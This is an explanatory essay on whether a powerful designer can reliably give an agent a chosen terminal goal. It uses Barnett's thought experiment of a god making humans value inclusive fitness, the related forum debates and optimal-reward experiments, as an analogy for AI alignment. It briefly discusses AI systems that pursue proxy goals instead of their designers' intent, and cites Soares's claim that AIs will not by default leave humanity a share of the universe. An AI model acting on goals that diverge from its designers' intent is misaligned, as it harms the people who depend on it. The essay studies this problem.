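# Can a more capable designer reliably give another agent a chosen terminal goal?

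## The thought experiment and its rules

In one family of thought experiments, a designer with great power over another agent, the recipient, tries to make it value a chosen thing for its own sake. The designer may be a god, a breeder, the founders of a religious community or a company that trains language models. The recipient is usually a human being, and the chosen goal is usually inclusive fitness, the biologist W. D. Hamilton's measure of an individual's genetic success by its effects on its own and its relatives' reproduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Sociobiology* describes inclusive fitness as an expansion of Darwinian fitness and dates it to Hamilton's 1964 work. Forum writers call it inclusive genetic fitness, or IGF.

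Hardly anyone makes inclusive fitness their main goal. People use contraception, have vasectomies and adopt strangers' children. A god who wanted them to care about inclusive fitness above all else would therefore have to change them. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has made the most detailed attempt to work out how, and he finds no plan that he trusts. How far this result applies to designers in general depends on the rules he set.

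### Terminal, instrumental and proxy goals

A terminal goal is something an agent values for its own sake. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals* gives delicious food as an example, because someone who enjoys chocolate needs no further reason to want some.

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues only because it serves another goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes a shopper who wants chocolate. The supermarket that sells it is a mile's drive away, and the shopper needs keys to get into the car, so the shopper pockets them. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket, and the shopper no longer has a reason to carry the keys. In principle, a fair way to tell instrumental goals from terminal ones is to remove the end a goal serves and see whether the agent still pursues the goal.

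A proxy goal is correlated with the designer's target in the circumstances where the goal formed, but may not be elsewhere. For example, a taste for sweet things was a good guide to nourishment when people found sugar mainly in ripe fruit and honey, but it is a much worse one in a supermarket.

A goal can be both terminal, meaning that the recipient wants it for its own sake, and a proxy, meaning that it stands in for the designer's target. The shopper wants the chocolate for itself, whatever sugar once did for anyone's survival. A recipient can also pursue the designer's target only as a means to something else, which causes the designer more trouble. Somebody who raises ten children because the neighbours admire large families behaves roughly like a person devoted to fitness, but only until the neighbours change their minds. The god, watching from outside, may see no difference for years.

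### What the god can do and what it does not know

Barnett's exercise grew out of an argument about AI. The essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* sets the argument out in three steps. First, evolution optimised humans for inclusive fitness. Second, humans did not end up explicitly pursuing fitness, as their use of contraception shows. Third, developers who optimise an AI for some goal should therefore not expect the AI to pursue that goal explicitly. The essay calls the first step a verbal shorthand that is technically incorrect, and the second misleading at best.

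Much of that dispute doesn't apply to Barnett's thought experiment, because he replaces evolution with a real planner. The god has a target, knows what it is and can think ahead, whereas natural selection wants nothing and arguably has no target. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky imagines a human who wonders why evolution did not simply make people obsessed with fitness, and thinks "It would have been so easy". Barnett in effect lets that human take evolution's place. He also has a practical reason for choosing humans as the recipients of the goal. Discussions of whether an AI "wants" anything tend to get stuck on terminology, whereas nobody doubts that people want things.

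The god is omnipotent but only as smart as present-day people. It kills some humans and clones others, questions couples who are about to have sex, controls a society by threats for generations, and at one point travels in time. It may also try to rewire brains or rewrite the genome, but it does not know which changes would produce a person devoted to inclusive fitness. Nobody alive today knows this, and Barnett maintains that this holds even if we assume better medical technology.

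Barnett's god has to work from outside because it doesn't know the right modification. It decides who reproduces and what children grow up hearing, then sees what sort of person results. If it knew which change to make, it would make that change directly and the exercise would end immediately.

### What counts as success

The goal in Barnett's thought experiment is a population of humans who are just as intelligent as current humans and who primarily and terminally care about maximising inclusive fitness. The intelligence requirement prevents the god from breeding less intelligent creatures with few wants and little ability to find loopholes. The word "terminally" excludes someone who has ten children to win the neighbours' approval.

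The word "primarily" rules out present-day humans. Barnett grants that evolution has partly succeeded, since people care about their children and sometimes about their bloodline. But this care can easily stop serving fitness, in people and in other animals. A hen, for example, will raise ducklings if someone swaps her eggs. Nate Soares argues in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) that people regularly trade fitness off against other things they value, which someone who put fitness first would not do. Humans could have a great many descendants and still fail Barnett's test, because the test concerns what they care about.

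He also wants the result to be robust, which is what "reliably" means in the general question. The goal has to survive in circumstances unlike those in which it formed. It also has to survive value drift, which is change in what a person or a community values after the designer has stopped intervening. For example, a person may think hard about ethics and conclude that fitness is not worth caring about, or a community may keep its creed for a while and then revise it, as religions do.

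This is a high bar. It is not obvious that any human has one primary goal in the sense required. A god who would settle for people who gladly have large families and look after their nieces and nephews would need much less, and some methods that fail Barnett's test might work well for that purpose.

Barnett suggests that the god's task may be easier than aligning an AI, since a god can smite humans who get out of hand. He remarks that humans who decided to kill the god could mean trouble, but he does not pursue that possibility. The god can therefore fail and try again, which a designer facing a dangerous agent perhaps could not. Barnett also sets morality aside, saying that the proposals would be wrong to carry out and that inclusive fitness is not a moral imperative.

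Fitness is the target partly for convenience, and Barnett mostly expects the same difficulties with any similarly abstract and specific concept. He anticipates the objection that humans manage to care about human values, which are themselves abstract and specific, so it cannot be very hard to make them care about something of the kind. He replies that this is "drawing the target around the arrow", because an observer could call whatever people had come to value a success afterwards, whereas the god has to name its target first and then hit it. The reply seems right, but it only removes a reason for optimism. It does not establish that every abstract target is as hard to instil as fitness, which Barnett offers only as an expectation.

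### Having the concept and caring about it

The god's basic problem is that by the time people can understand inclusive fitness, they already want other things. Gregor Mendel conceived of genetics in the 1860s, and Hamilton arrived at inclusive fitness a century later. Before that, nobody could have cared about inclusive fitness as such, because nobody had the idea. Desires are far older. Barnett thinks one can ascribe them to our ancestors at least as far back as the early vertebrates, and chimpanzees like food and sex but can't learn what fitness is. Desires also come first in each human life. A child wants warmth, food and safety, and perhaps to be a fireman, years before it can follow a lesson on genes.

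Barnett draws a two-part challenge from this. The god must get humans to have the concept of inclusive fitness and to care about it deeply. Success at one part does not guarantee success at the other. For example, a biology student can define inclusive fitness perfectly in an exam and want no children.

The god has two ways of working on each part. It can use selection, letting some variants reproduce more than others until the trait is inborn, or it can use learning within a single lifetime. Two parts with two possible origins make four approaches. Barnett tries out four proposals, but they do not match the four approaches one to one:

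1. Provide selection pressure against proxy goals, so that people who have sex they know will be childless leave fewer descendants.
2. Use culture, by raising children in a society where everybody learns genetics and learns that fitness matters most.
3. Instil an inborn sense of fitness, by breeding people who can tell whether sex will lead to offspring and then breeding them to act on it.
4. Select for people who easily learn the concept and who value it once they have it. Barnett speaks here of a "slot", an inborn readiness to value whatever concept later fills a certain role in the mind.

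| Concept of fitness | Caring about fitness | Barnett's proposals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inborn | Inborn | Selection against proxy goals; an inborn sense of fitness |
| Learned | Inborn | The slot; culture, on one reading |
| Learned | Learned | Culture, on another reading |
| Inborn | Learned | None |

Culture appears twice because it is unclear how much of people's motivation comes from it. Evolution may already have given people general drives to pursue things hard, so that the god's schools and priests only have to direct those drives at fitness. Or the schools and priests may have to supply everything, both the concept of fitness and the belief that one ought to maximise it. Barnett thinks the attempt fails either way, because in the first case nobody can direct the drives precisely at such a specific concept, and in the second nobody knows how to raise people so that they lastingly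 hold that belief.

The empty row would describe people who are born with a sense of which acts spread their genes, and whose parents teach them to put that sense first. This approach is unattractive, probably because it would need both selection and teaching to work. Barnett finds that selection has great difficulty building in so abstract a concept, and that teaching does not reliably determine what people care about.

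He says the proposals may be flawed and expects that better ones exist. The exercise is a survey of some fairly obvious plans and how they go wrong, and is far from a proof that no plan could work.

### Three senses of "more capable"

A designer can exceed a recipient in several respects, and the phrase "more capable" doesn't distinguish between them. The exercise therefore doesn't necessarily show that even a god could not reliably give another agent a chosen terminal goal.

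Power is what the designer can do to the recipient and its surroundings. Knowledge of the recipient's mind means knowing how it comes to have its goals, and in particular which changes would produce which goals. Intelligence is the general ability to work things out, including things nobody has worked out yet. These three often occur separately. A confidence trickster may understand his victim's mind very well while having no power over him and being no more intelligent. For thousands of years, dog breeders had great power over dogs and were far more intelligent than them, but nobody knew what a gene was.

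Barnett's god has more power than we do, but it is no more intelligent and knows no more about human minds. His result therefore does not by itself answer the question for a more intelligent designer. If the god had found a method that worked, a more intelligent designer with the same powers could have copied it. But the god's failure does not show that such a designer would also fail, because the designer might discover the modification that present-day people cannot specify.

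It is also unclear whether the god would have to stay ignorant. Barnett guesses that breeding a slot for fitness might take anywhere from tens to thousands of generations. In that time, human scientists of ordinary intelligence with a god's freedom to experiment on brains and genomes would presumably learn a lot about where human goals come from. The ground rules still hold the god's knowledge at today's level, and Barnett ends by leaving open whether directly altering human brains would help. The restriction makes sense for his purpose because AI developers can alter any number inside a model but mostly do not know which alterations would give it the goal they have in mind, and they are already training models without that knowledge.

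## Inclusive fitness as a target, and how near humans already come

Barnett's god has to define its target before it can instill it. Biologists have a definition of inclusive fitness, but Hamilton devised it to explain why animals help their relatives, not to give an agent a goal. A designer who wants to use it as a goal still has several choices to make, and those choices determine whether present-day humans are already remarkably close to the target or have hardly started.

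### Hamilton's definition

Older mathematical models of natural selection counted only an individual's own offspring. Hamilton (1964) pointed out in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* that such models have almost no room for traits that on average harm the individuals who have them. Yet a bird that gives an alarm call probably makes itself easier for a predator to spot, and worker ants raise the queen's larvae instead of having young of their own.

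Hamilton's solution rests on the fact that relatives carry copies of the same genes. If a person carries a certain gene, each child or full sibling has a one-half chance of carrying a copy, each half-sibling a one-quarter chance, and each first cousin a one-eighth chance. Biologists call this probability the coefficient of relatedness, or r. At any place in the genome where a person has two genes, one from each parent, let c₂ be the probability that a relative has inherited copies of both from shared ancestors, and c₁ the probability of a copy of only one. Then r = c₂ + ½c₁. Full siblings have a one-quarter chance of matching on both genes and a one-half chance of matching on only one, so r = ¼ + ½ × ½ = ½.

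To find an individual's inclusive fitness, start with the number of offspring it raises to adulthood. Subtract the offspring it owes to other individuals' help, and add back any it lost through the harm they did. Then add the effects of its own actions on other individuals' reproduction, each multiplied by r:

*inclusive fitness = (own offspring − offspring owed to others' help) + the sum, over all relatives, of r × (offspring the individual's actions add to that relative)*

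Harm to a relative counts as a negative number. Effects on strangers count for nothing, because their r is practically zero. An extra child for one's brother counts half as much as a child of one's own, which counts as one, because a niece has a one-quarter chance of carrying a given gene, half the chance for one's own child.

Biologists derive Hamilton's rule from this. As Birch puts it in *The philosophy of social evolution*, natural selection favours a social behaviour if and only if rb > c, where r is the relatedness between actor and recipient, b is how much the behaviour increases the recipient's reproduction, and c is how much it reduces the actor's own. Helping a full sibling is therefore favoured only if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses, and helping a first cousin only if the cousin gains more than eight times as much. In Hamilton's model, everyone would die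 to save more than two brothers or more than eight first cousins, but not to save a single person.

Nobody has to do this sum for the rule to hold. Birch, a philosopher of biology, retells the story that the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane worked out the figures for brothers and cousins in a London pub in the 1950s. Haldane also wrote that he had twice pulled possibly drowning people out of the water and had no time for such calculations. Hamilton claimed only that organisms should evolve to behave as though they were trying to maximise their inclusive fitness, whereas Barnett's god wants people who actually are trying to.

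### A common way to get the sum wrong

Suppose a man has two children and has had no help with them. His brother has four, two of whom survived only because their uncle fed them. The uncle's inclusive fitness is 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3. A common mistake is to write 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4, which gives the uncle credit for two children his brother would have raised anyway.

Grafen (1982), in *How not to measure inclusive fitness*, warned biologists against adding the whole reproductive output of an individual's kin, weighted by relatedness. This calculation is still easy to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it, though it says that it is simplifying the mathematics.

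The simple sum counts some children twice. It gives the brother 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 5 and the uncle 4, a total of 9 for two men who have six children between them. Hamilton's definition gives the brother only 2, because he has his other two children thanks to the uncle, and those two count only toward the uncle's score.

For a single decision, the mistake is mostly harmless. Suppose that feeding his nephews left the uncle with two children of his own instead of three. Then rb = 0.5 × 2 = 1 and c = 1, so he breaks even. Hamilton's definition gives him 3 whether he helps or not. The simple sum gives him 4 in both cases, because it adds 0.5 × 2 = 1 for the brother's other two children each time.

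The simple sum misleads when a designer uses it to compare people. A childless man who has never helped anyone, but whose five siblings have four children each, scores 0.5 × 20 = 10, but his real inclusive fitness is zero. A god who cloned the top scorers would be cloning people from large families, regardless of what they had done or cared about.

### What the designer still has to decide

The goal could be to promote either the person's inclusive fitness or the person's genes. Hamilton's equations describe averages over everyone with a given genotype, although he also thought the inclusive fitness of a single individual was a useful idea. What raises a person's inclusive fitness is usually good for their genes too, but there are exceptions, such as gene drives. A gene drive is a stretch of DNA that gets into more than the normal half of the carrier's offspring, and it can spread even if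 it does the carrier some harm. A recipient who wants to promote "my genes" would need to know whether to help such a gene or protect the rest of the genome from it.

The god would also have to define relatedness carefully. Frank (2013) notes that Hamilton could at first describe the proper measure only roughly and refined it in 1970. The measure concerns copies inherited from recent shared ancestors, which a recipient could easily miss. Any two humans have nearly all their DNA in common, so a recipient who took "copies of my genes" literally might value strangers' children almost as much as its own, which the god did not intend.

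The designer must also set a time horizon, specifying whether the recipient should count children, grandchildren, or descendants in a thousand years. Hamilton's model covers an organism that reproduces once, at the end of a fixed period, which isn't how people live. Someone counting great-grandchildren might have four children and save for their houses, instead of having twelve and educating none of them, as someone counting children might. Doulcier (2020) worries that if biologists may pick a definition of fitness to suit the occasion, two of them could watch the same population, with all the relevant information, and disagree about whether natural selection was happening at all. A god inspecting its humans would have the same difficulty unless it had fixed the definition beforehand.

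Using inclusive fitness as a target also requires a choice between absolute and relative numbers. A commenter on Jacob Cannell's essay *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) illustrated the difference with two imaginary genes. Carriers of gene A have slightly more offspring than non-carriers, but every copy of A slightly lowers the reproduction of the whole species. Gene B has the opposite effects. If the environment can support only a fixed number of animals, A spreads until every animal has it and B disappears, even if the species then dies out. A textbook example is a bush that evolves a trunk. It shades its neighbours and takes their water, so trees replace bushes. The trees then shade each other and bear less fruit than the bushes did.

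The commenter concluded that evolution selects for a gene's share of the gene pool, regardless of the total number of copies. Someone replied that, by this measure, a gene would score perfectly if it cut a population from a million to ten and all ten survivors carried it. *Does natural selection, in general, really go by inclusive relative reproductive fitness?* takes a middle position, that the focus on shares within a species applies only to species that reproduce sexually.

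Biologists may be able to leave this question to context, but a designer has to settle it because the two versions would produce very different people. Someone who wants as many descendants as possible has no reason to object to strangers having large families, unless food is short. Someone who wants the largest possible share of the next generation always has a reason to stop strangers from having children.

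Finally, the designer has to say what counts as a descendant. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Nate Soares asks parents whether they would protest if their children were going to move from flesh to silicon, on the ground that nearly everything of value would be lost with the genomes. He expects that they would not. Alex Turner replied in a comment that the example mainly shows how poorly defined the target is. Our ancestors' history fits "more copies of these genomes" and "more copies of this information, in whatever medium" equally well, because the two always went together. Turner is right about evolution, but Barnett's god can simply stipulate whether silicon counts. It would have to think of the case first, though, and a mind no cleverer than ours will miss others.

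### Whether the measure is always well defined

Some biologists doubt that inclusive fitness is a definite quantity in most cases. Allen, Nowak and Wilson (2013) criticize the definition's assumption that reproductive success can be divided into separate amounts, each due to one individual, and added up. The definition needs this assumption because it subtracts the offspring an individual has because of others' help and adds the offspring others have because of its help.

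Often there is no way to divide the credit for a relative's survival among those who helped. Suppose two uncles save their nephew from a river by holding a rope together, and either alone would have failed. If each gets credit for a whole nephew, the nephew is counted twice. Giving each uncle half is a convention, and no fact supports it over other conventions. Hamilton listed a related weakness in his model, which assumes that the size of an effect does not depend on the state of the individual who receives it. Under that assumption, a loaf is worth the same to a starving man as to a full one.

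Allen, Nowak and Wilson argue that the assumption fails for most evolutionary processes. Supporters of inclusive fitness theory had tried to avoid the assumption with a linear regression method, but Allen, Nowak and Wilson call the claims based on that method unfounded. They conclude that no part of the theory is needed to determine whether selection favours a mutation that changes social behaviour.

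In *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, Levin and Grafen (2019) defend inclusive fitness as an approximation that biologists need to explain why organisms look designed. They accept that other quantities, such as plain offspring number, correctly predict changes in gene frequency in a wider range of models. Birch thinks that an exact and very general form of Hamilton's rule exists, and credits it to a 1992 paper by David Queller. But r, b and c in Queller's version are statistics averaged over all interacting pairs in a population, and they can change as the population changes. In LSE's *Where does altruism come from* (2015), Birch calls the most general version of the rule an "organizing principle" that is not very useful for making testable predictions.

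Both versions pose a problem for a designer. A person could at least try to maximise Hamilton's sum, but in many situations it has no definite value. Queller's version holds very generally, but it is an average over everybody's interactions, which no single person can set out to maximise. These problems probably matter little for everyday decisions, because a parent deciding whether to have another child, or an aunt deciding whether to pay her niece's school fees, gets roughly the same answer on any version. They would matter more if the recipient pursued the goal relentlessly and looked for unusual ways to score.

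### What Soares claims about people

Soares wrote his essay because people kept disputing his statement that humans do not maximise inclusive fitness, and he suspected that they were running several claims together. He separates three:

1. People do not literally maximise inclusive fitness, and they regularly trade it off against other things.
2. If an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include inclusive fitness, the future would not be particularly good.
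3. Niceness is not something that minds have as a matter of course, so AIs will not by default leave humanity a significant part of the universe in a spirit of cooperation.

He hopes the claim about people is uncontroversial, argues for the claim about an AI's objectives, and leaves niceness for another occasion. Only the claim about people is relevant to how much work Barnett's god has left to do.

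Soares supports it with two imaginary offers. In one, somebody proposes to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art with a module that uses calculation to serve the same functions better, such as getting you to settle in safe places with plenty of food. If you fear that losing your taste for art would put off potential partners, the offer includes just enough extra attractiveness to make up for it. Somebody who cared about fitness above all would accept at once. Soares says he would refuse, and it is hard to imagine many people accepting.

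In the other, harsher offer, somebody kills you now and replaces you with an entity that uses your atoms to promote your genes' inclusive fitness as much as those atoms allow. For a fitness maximiser, this is practically the best possible offer, but Soares expects his readers to find it abhorrent.

People might refuse the replacement because they don't want to die, whatever the reward. Soares says he would gladly accept a replacement that worked for his "CEV" (coherent extrapolated volition), which is roughly what he would want if he knew more and had thought for longer. But he would expect the replacement to bring him back before long, which makes the sacrifice much smaller. The offer of the scenery module is the better test because nobody has to die. Both offers show that fitness does not come first for people, but they can't show how much people value it as a lower priority.

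Soares also considers the counterargument that no small change to human psychology would greatly increase a person's fitness, since evolution would already have made it. Turner doubts this because natural selection acts on genes and has no direct access to high-level traits, such as how ready a person is to cheat on a partner given what they know about their circumstances. If Turner is right, a god might be able to find minds that are not very different from ours but have much higher fitness, which evolution has not produced.

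### The argument from human numbers

Cannell thinks that evolution succeeded with humans and that Soares is looking at the wrong evidence. If we measure success by the number of copies of a species' genes, and a typical great ape species would score 1, humans score more than 10,000. The figure is plausible, because there are more than eight billion people and no other great ape species numbers more than a few hundred thousand.

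Cannell also argues that failure would have meant a species becoming intelligent, losing interest in reproducing and dying out. Archaeologists would now be digging up the ruins of cities built by dinosaurs or early elephants, but they have found none. He admits that we would not be here if our own ancestors had gone that way, but other species might have, and as far as he knows none did. He thinks it is a mistake to complain that people don't think about fitness when they make love or eat, because only the fitness they achieve matters.

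Cannell debated this with a critic who writes as TekhneMakre in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). TekhneMakre points out that people "very very obviously" fail to maximise the relative frequency of their genes, although they have the opportunity and often know it. Cannell answers that selection works this way, and that most individuals in many species fail to reproduce. He also argues that people have been changing the world to suit what they want for about ten thousand years, so if those wants were badly out of line with fitness, the world should by now be a poor place for human genes. Because it is an extremely good one, he concludes that the mismatch cannot have been large.

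TekhneMakre replies that the large human population is a by-product. People invent technology for their own reasons, technology gives them power, and so far more power has meant more people. TekhneMakre would judge what people want by what they do once they are no longer busy acquiring means. This resembles the test for instrumental goals, which removes the end and checks whether the pursuit continues. Cannell objects that calling the large population temporary assumes a future that hasn't happened. TekhneMakre answers that people's stated and felt intentions are already evidence, and admits to hoping, as TekhneMakre imagines others do, for an end to the regime in which copies of DNA multiply.

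Cannell is right that a predicted decline is not yet evidence, but his argument has a gap that future data could not fill. If the target is a gene's share of the human gene pool, the shares of all the competing variants add up to one whether there are eight billion people or eight thousand. By that measure, the species as a whole cannot do well or badly, and its population size is irrelevant.

Cannell also concedes that a population can be aligned with inclusive fitness even if nearly every individual in it is not, because the individuals' departures average out. This matters for a designer with only a few recipients, whose departures may not average out. Cannell imagines one medieval person suddenly taking over the world by magic and remaking it as he pleased. He puts the chance that the resulting world would still do reasonably well by inclusive fitness at between 50 and 90 per cent, and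 regards the remaining risk as high.

### Whether evolution had a target at all

By the end of the debate, TekhneMakre had come to think that it makes little sense to call humans misaligned with evolution, because evolution has no preferences about the long-run future. TekhneMakre proposed the term "selection-misaligned" for an agent that was strongly selected for one thing but pursues another.

Kaj Sotala, in his essay on fitness as a measure of selection strength, goes further and denies that evolution selected for fitness. He imagines breeding 100 moths for a light colour, starting with 60 per cent light colour genes. He lets all the light moths breed, along with three-quarters of the in-between ones and half of the dark ones. Each moth that breeds contributes a hundred genes to the next generation, which raises the light variety's share to 67.5 per cent. One can then calculate each variety's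 fitness as the number of copies it leaves per starting copy, which is 45 for the light variety and 32.5 for the dark one.

Sotala bred the moths for lightness, and the fitness figures measure how strongly he favoured it, so it would be strange to say he bred them for fitness. The calculation is the same if birds do the choosing. *Concepts of fitness and selection* supports this reading. It examines four major definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that under each one, fitness can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection.

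A commenter on Sotala's essay thought that the comparison with a breeder partly fails, because a breeder chooses a colour and then arranges which animals survive, whereas in the wild the moth colour that survives best depends on whether the trees are sooty. The favoured colour changes when the soot goes, but selection still favours survival and reproduction, so the commenter thought it more accurate to say that selection was for these than for any colour. That seems a fair point about moths in general, but it gives no reason to expect any particular moth, or any person, to care about survival and reproduction.

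Sotala also disputes that contraception marks a break with the past. Foraging peoples have long limited their families by infanticide. The Aché of Paraguay killed about a fifth of their children, and an anthropological study of Ayoreo women in Bolivia recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births. Foragers, for whom small children are a burden, tend to have fewer than farmers, who can put children to work. Sotala infers that evolution gave people a desire for children alongside many other desires, and a way of weighing them that responds to circumstances, which people still use when they have contraceptives. Soares describes people in much the same way, as trading children off against other things, but the two disagree about whether to call this a failure.

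As the moth example shows, telling Barnett's god to "select for fitness" is an empty instruction, because whatever the god allows to breed will have higher fitness by definition. The god would have to select for *caring* about fitness, which is a trait like the moths' lightness, except that nobody can see it.

### How humans score on each version

If the god wanted many humans, it has them. But some creatures that care nothing for fitness also score high on the same measure. A commenter on Cannell's essay suggested measuring total body mass, and noted that cattle beat us because we breed them for food. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* considers all life, of which trees and bacteria arguably make up more than people do. A high score on such measures is therefore no evidence about what a creature values.

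If the god wanted a population that keeps growing because its members want children, the figures are less encouraging. The world's population passed eight billion in 2022, roughly double its size in the mid-1970s, while the number of births per woman fell by nearly half over the same period. The growth came largely from children and adults living longer and from earlier, larger generations reaching the age of parenthood. A commenter writing around 2023 gave the world fertility rate as 2.3 children per woman, compared with the usual figure of 2.1 for a stable population. The rate has been falling for decades, so it is probably somewhat lower now. Many developed countries are already well under 2.1. A population with 1.5 children per woman and no immigration would roughly halve in two generations.

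The commenter did not see this as a problem for evolution, because groups with more children will replace groups with fewer, as some religious communities already seem set to do. Another commenter drew the opposite lesson, arguing that the people with the most freedom to choose how many children they have tend, on average, to have fewer, which reduces their genes' share of the next generation.

If the god wanted each person to leave as many descendants as possible, humans do very badly. A commenter on *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* compares ordinary men, most of whom have one or two children, if any, with sperm donors reported in newspapers to have more than a hundred. The commenter estimates that nearly all men are passing up an increase in fitness of over 10,000 per cent that would require only some travel. The strongest known selection in recent human evolution,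 for the ability to digest milk as an adult, involved an advantage of about 5 per cent. A man unable to donate could still persuade his brother to do it, which would be worth half as much by Hamilton's weights, or a cousin, which would be worth an eighth, but hardly anyone seems to have tried this.

The essay applies a looser standard, and humans come closer to meeting it. It remarks on how often people who could have sex without consequences decide to have children, and on the fact that some go through IVF to have them. A 2022 survey that Sotala cites is consistent with this, since 22 per cent of respondents neither had children nor wanted any, and the other 78 per cent had children or wanted them. A god who had set out only to make people want children could be fairly satisfied with that result.

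Barnett's god wants people who value inclusive fitness for its own sake and above everything else. TekhneMakre suggests as real examples the most prolific sperm donors, women who freely choose to have a dozen children, and Genghis Khan. Even these examples are doubtful, because we cannot tell people's motives from the number of their descendants. A man with two hundred donor children may like being needed, or may enjoy the thought of so many people resembling him.

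## Why a designer may do better to instil proxy goals

Even a designer who cares only about fitness has good reason to give an agent other goals if the agent can't plan very far ahead or doesn't understand its world very well. People want food, sex, company and music for their own sake, and most of these wants are only loosely connected with fitness. Whether or not one calls that a failure, it isn't necessarily careless work, since a god who wanted fitness might also have given people other goals.

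### The obvious improvement

*Thou Art Godshatter* describes creatures devoted purely to fitness. They would have sex only to reproduce. They would eat because they had worked out that reproducing required food, and would give up sweets as soon as sweets harmed them. Women past menopause would look after their grandchildren until they became so ill that they consumed more than they contributed, and would then kill themselves. To the designer, such creatures would seem an improvement on humans, because they would never use contraception against the designer's wishes.

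Yudkowsky argues that a creature that sought only fitness would eat without a separate drive to eat, as long as it knew that starving creatures leave no children. Likewise, he argues, it would investigate idly without a separate drive of curiosity if it knew that doing so tends to be useful. A pure fitness-seeker is therefore possible in principle. It would be born with the concept of fitness and a set of facts about what leads to offspring, and it could discard any fact that became outdated.

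Yudkowsky gives two reasons why natural selection did not produce fitness maximisers. The first is that selection, as a designer, cannot replace a creature's whole system of motivation. Long before human ancestors could reason about distant consequences, animals had brains that learned from rewards such as the taste of fat. When the ability to reason evolved, using it to get the existing rewards was a much simpler change than rebuilding the whole system around fitness. Yudkowsky thinks another billion years of selection might complete that rebuilding, and he mentions the aliens in Niven and Pournelle's novel *The Mote in God's Eye*, who have been under selection for so long that they are turning into true fitness maximisers.

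The other reason is that the recipient may not know enough to pursue the terminal goal directly. An early animal could taste that an apple was sweet, but it could not foresee that eating sugar in autumn would give it the fat to survive the winter and mate in spring. Even a clever human would struggle, because biologists have only recently understood how returning favours and showing off in ways that are hard to fake contribute to reproductive success. Yudkowsky expects that an agent that set out to maximise inclusive fitness without this knowledge "would fall flat on its face".

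Replacing evolution with a god removes the problem with the designer, but the recipient is as limited as before.

### A twenty-step example

Suppose an animal lives for twenty steps and can eat or doze at each one. If it eats on at least fifteen steps, it has one offspring at the end. The designer wants it to have offspring. The animal looks only one step ahead, takes whichever action brings more reward in that step, and picks one at random if the rewards are equal.

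If the designer rewards the animal only for offspring, eating and dozing look equally good to it for the first nineteen steps, because neither produces offspring in the next step. It therefore chooses between them by coin toss, and can see that a meal might matter only at the last step. It reproduces only if it has eaten at least fourteen times by then, which has a probability of about 3 per cent. If the designer rewards it for eating instead, it eats at every step and always reproduces.

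An animal that can look twenty steps ahead and knows the fifteen-meal rule has its offspring under either reward, so rewarding meals no longer gives the designer any advantage.

Now suppose the only food at step ten is a tasty berry that makes the animal sterile. Both animals that want meals eat it, though the far-sighted one knows it will become sterile.

| What the animal can foresee | What the designer rewards | Chance of offspring | Chance with the berry |
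| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One step | Offspring | 3% | 0.8% |
| One step | Eating | 100% | 0% |
| Twenty steps | Offspring | 100% | 100% |
| Twenty steps | Eating | 100% | 0% |

The designer could make the berry taste bitter, but would have to know about the berry in advance. A proxy goal in effect requires the designer to look ahead on the animal's behalf.

### The optimal reward problem

Computer scientists have turned this idea into a general problem and tested it using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. Programmers usually take the reward as given, but Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, ask which reward a designer should choose.

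They start with an agent A, a set R of possible reward functions and a range of environments that the agent may face. A reward function assigns a number to each state the agent can be in. If A lives in one of the environments with reward function r, the result is a life history h, and the designer's fitness function F gives that history a score. The optimal reward function is

*r\* = the r in R that maximises the average of F(h) over the environments.*

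The agent never sees F. It only tries to collect r, and the designer picks the r that makes this particular agent score best on F. The best r can therefore depend on the agent's abilities as much as on what the designer wants.

In one of Singh and colleagues' experiments, an agent lives for 75,000 steps in a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for every step on which it is not hungry, and eating prevents hunger for only one step. Water adds nothing to fitness, but the agent cannot eat when thirsty, and after a drink it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty again on each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, many of which led to higher fitness than any reward function based only on whether the agent was hungry. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, 0.5 for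 being neither, and 1.0 for being thirsty but not hungry.

The agent spends nearly all its time hungry, so the important difference is between −0.05 and −0.01, which amounts to a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every reward function that beat the purely hunger-based ones penalised thirst, but a designer who had decided that "water is good for it" would still have needed to get the size of the penalty about right. When the reward for not being thirsty was too large, agents drank so often that they did not eat enough.

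The other experiment puts food in boxes. The agent has to open a closed box and eat on the very next step, before the food escapes. In one version there is no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so the agent cannot gain any fitness in that time. Out of 54,000 reward functions, the best for this version made hunger slightly less unpleasant when a box was half-open. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, which an observer would probably call play, and were ready to eat as soon as the food appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn how to get food from the boxes.

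### What the proxies make up for

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) examine when the designer's own measure is good enough. They include this measure among the candidate rewards, so the best candidate can never do worse than it. They claim that the best candidate will often do strictly better if the agent has limited abilities, and that this benefit is smaller with better agents.

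Sorg and colleagues' clearest test varies how far an agent can plan. A simulated bird lives in three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird can see where the worm is, but may be up to eight moves from eating it. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. If the bird plans three moves ahead and is rewarded only for eating worms, it wanders at random whenever the worm is more than three moves away. Sorg and colleagues therefore let the reward include a bonus for actions the bird had not recently taken in the same place, which makes it explore systematically.

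For each planning depth from zero to nine, they searched for the best mixture of the two rewards and averaged the results over 200 trials of 200,000 steps. The mixture made no difference at depth zero, where the bird did not plan and so could not respond to any reward, or from depth eight upwards, where the bird could always plan far enough ahead to reach the worm. It helped a great deal at the depths in between, and at some of them it helped at least as much as planning two moves further ahead.

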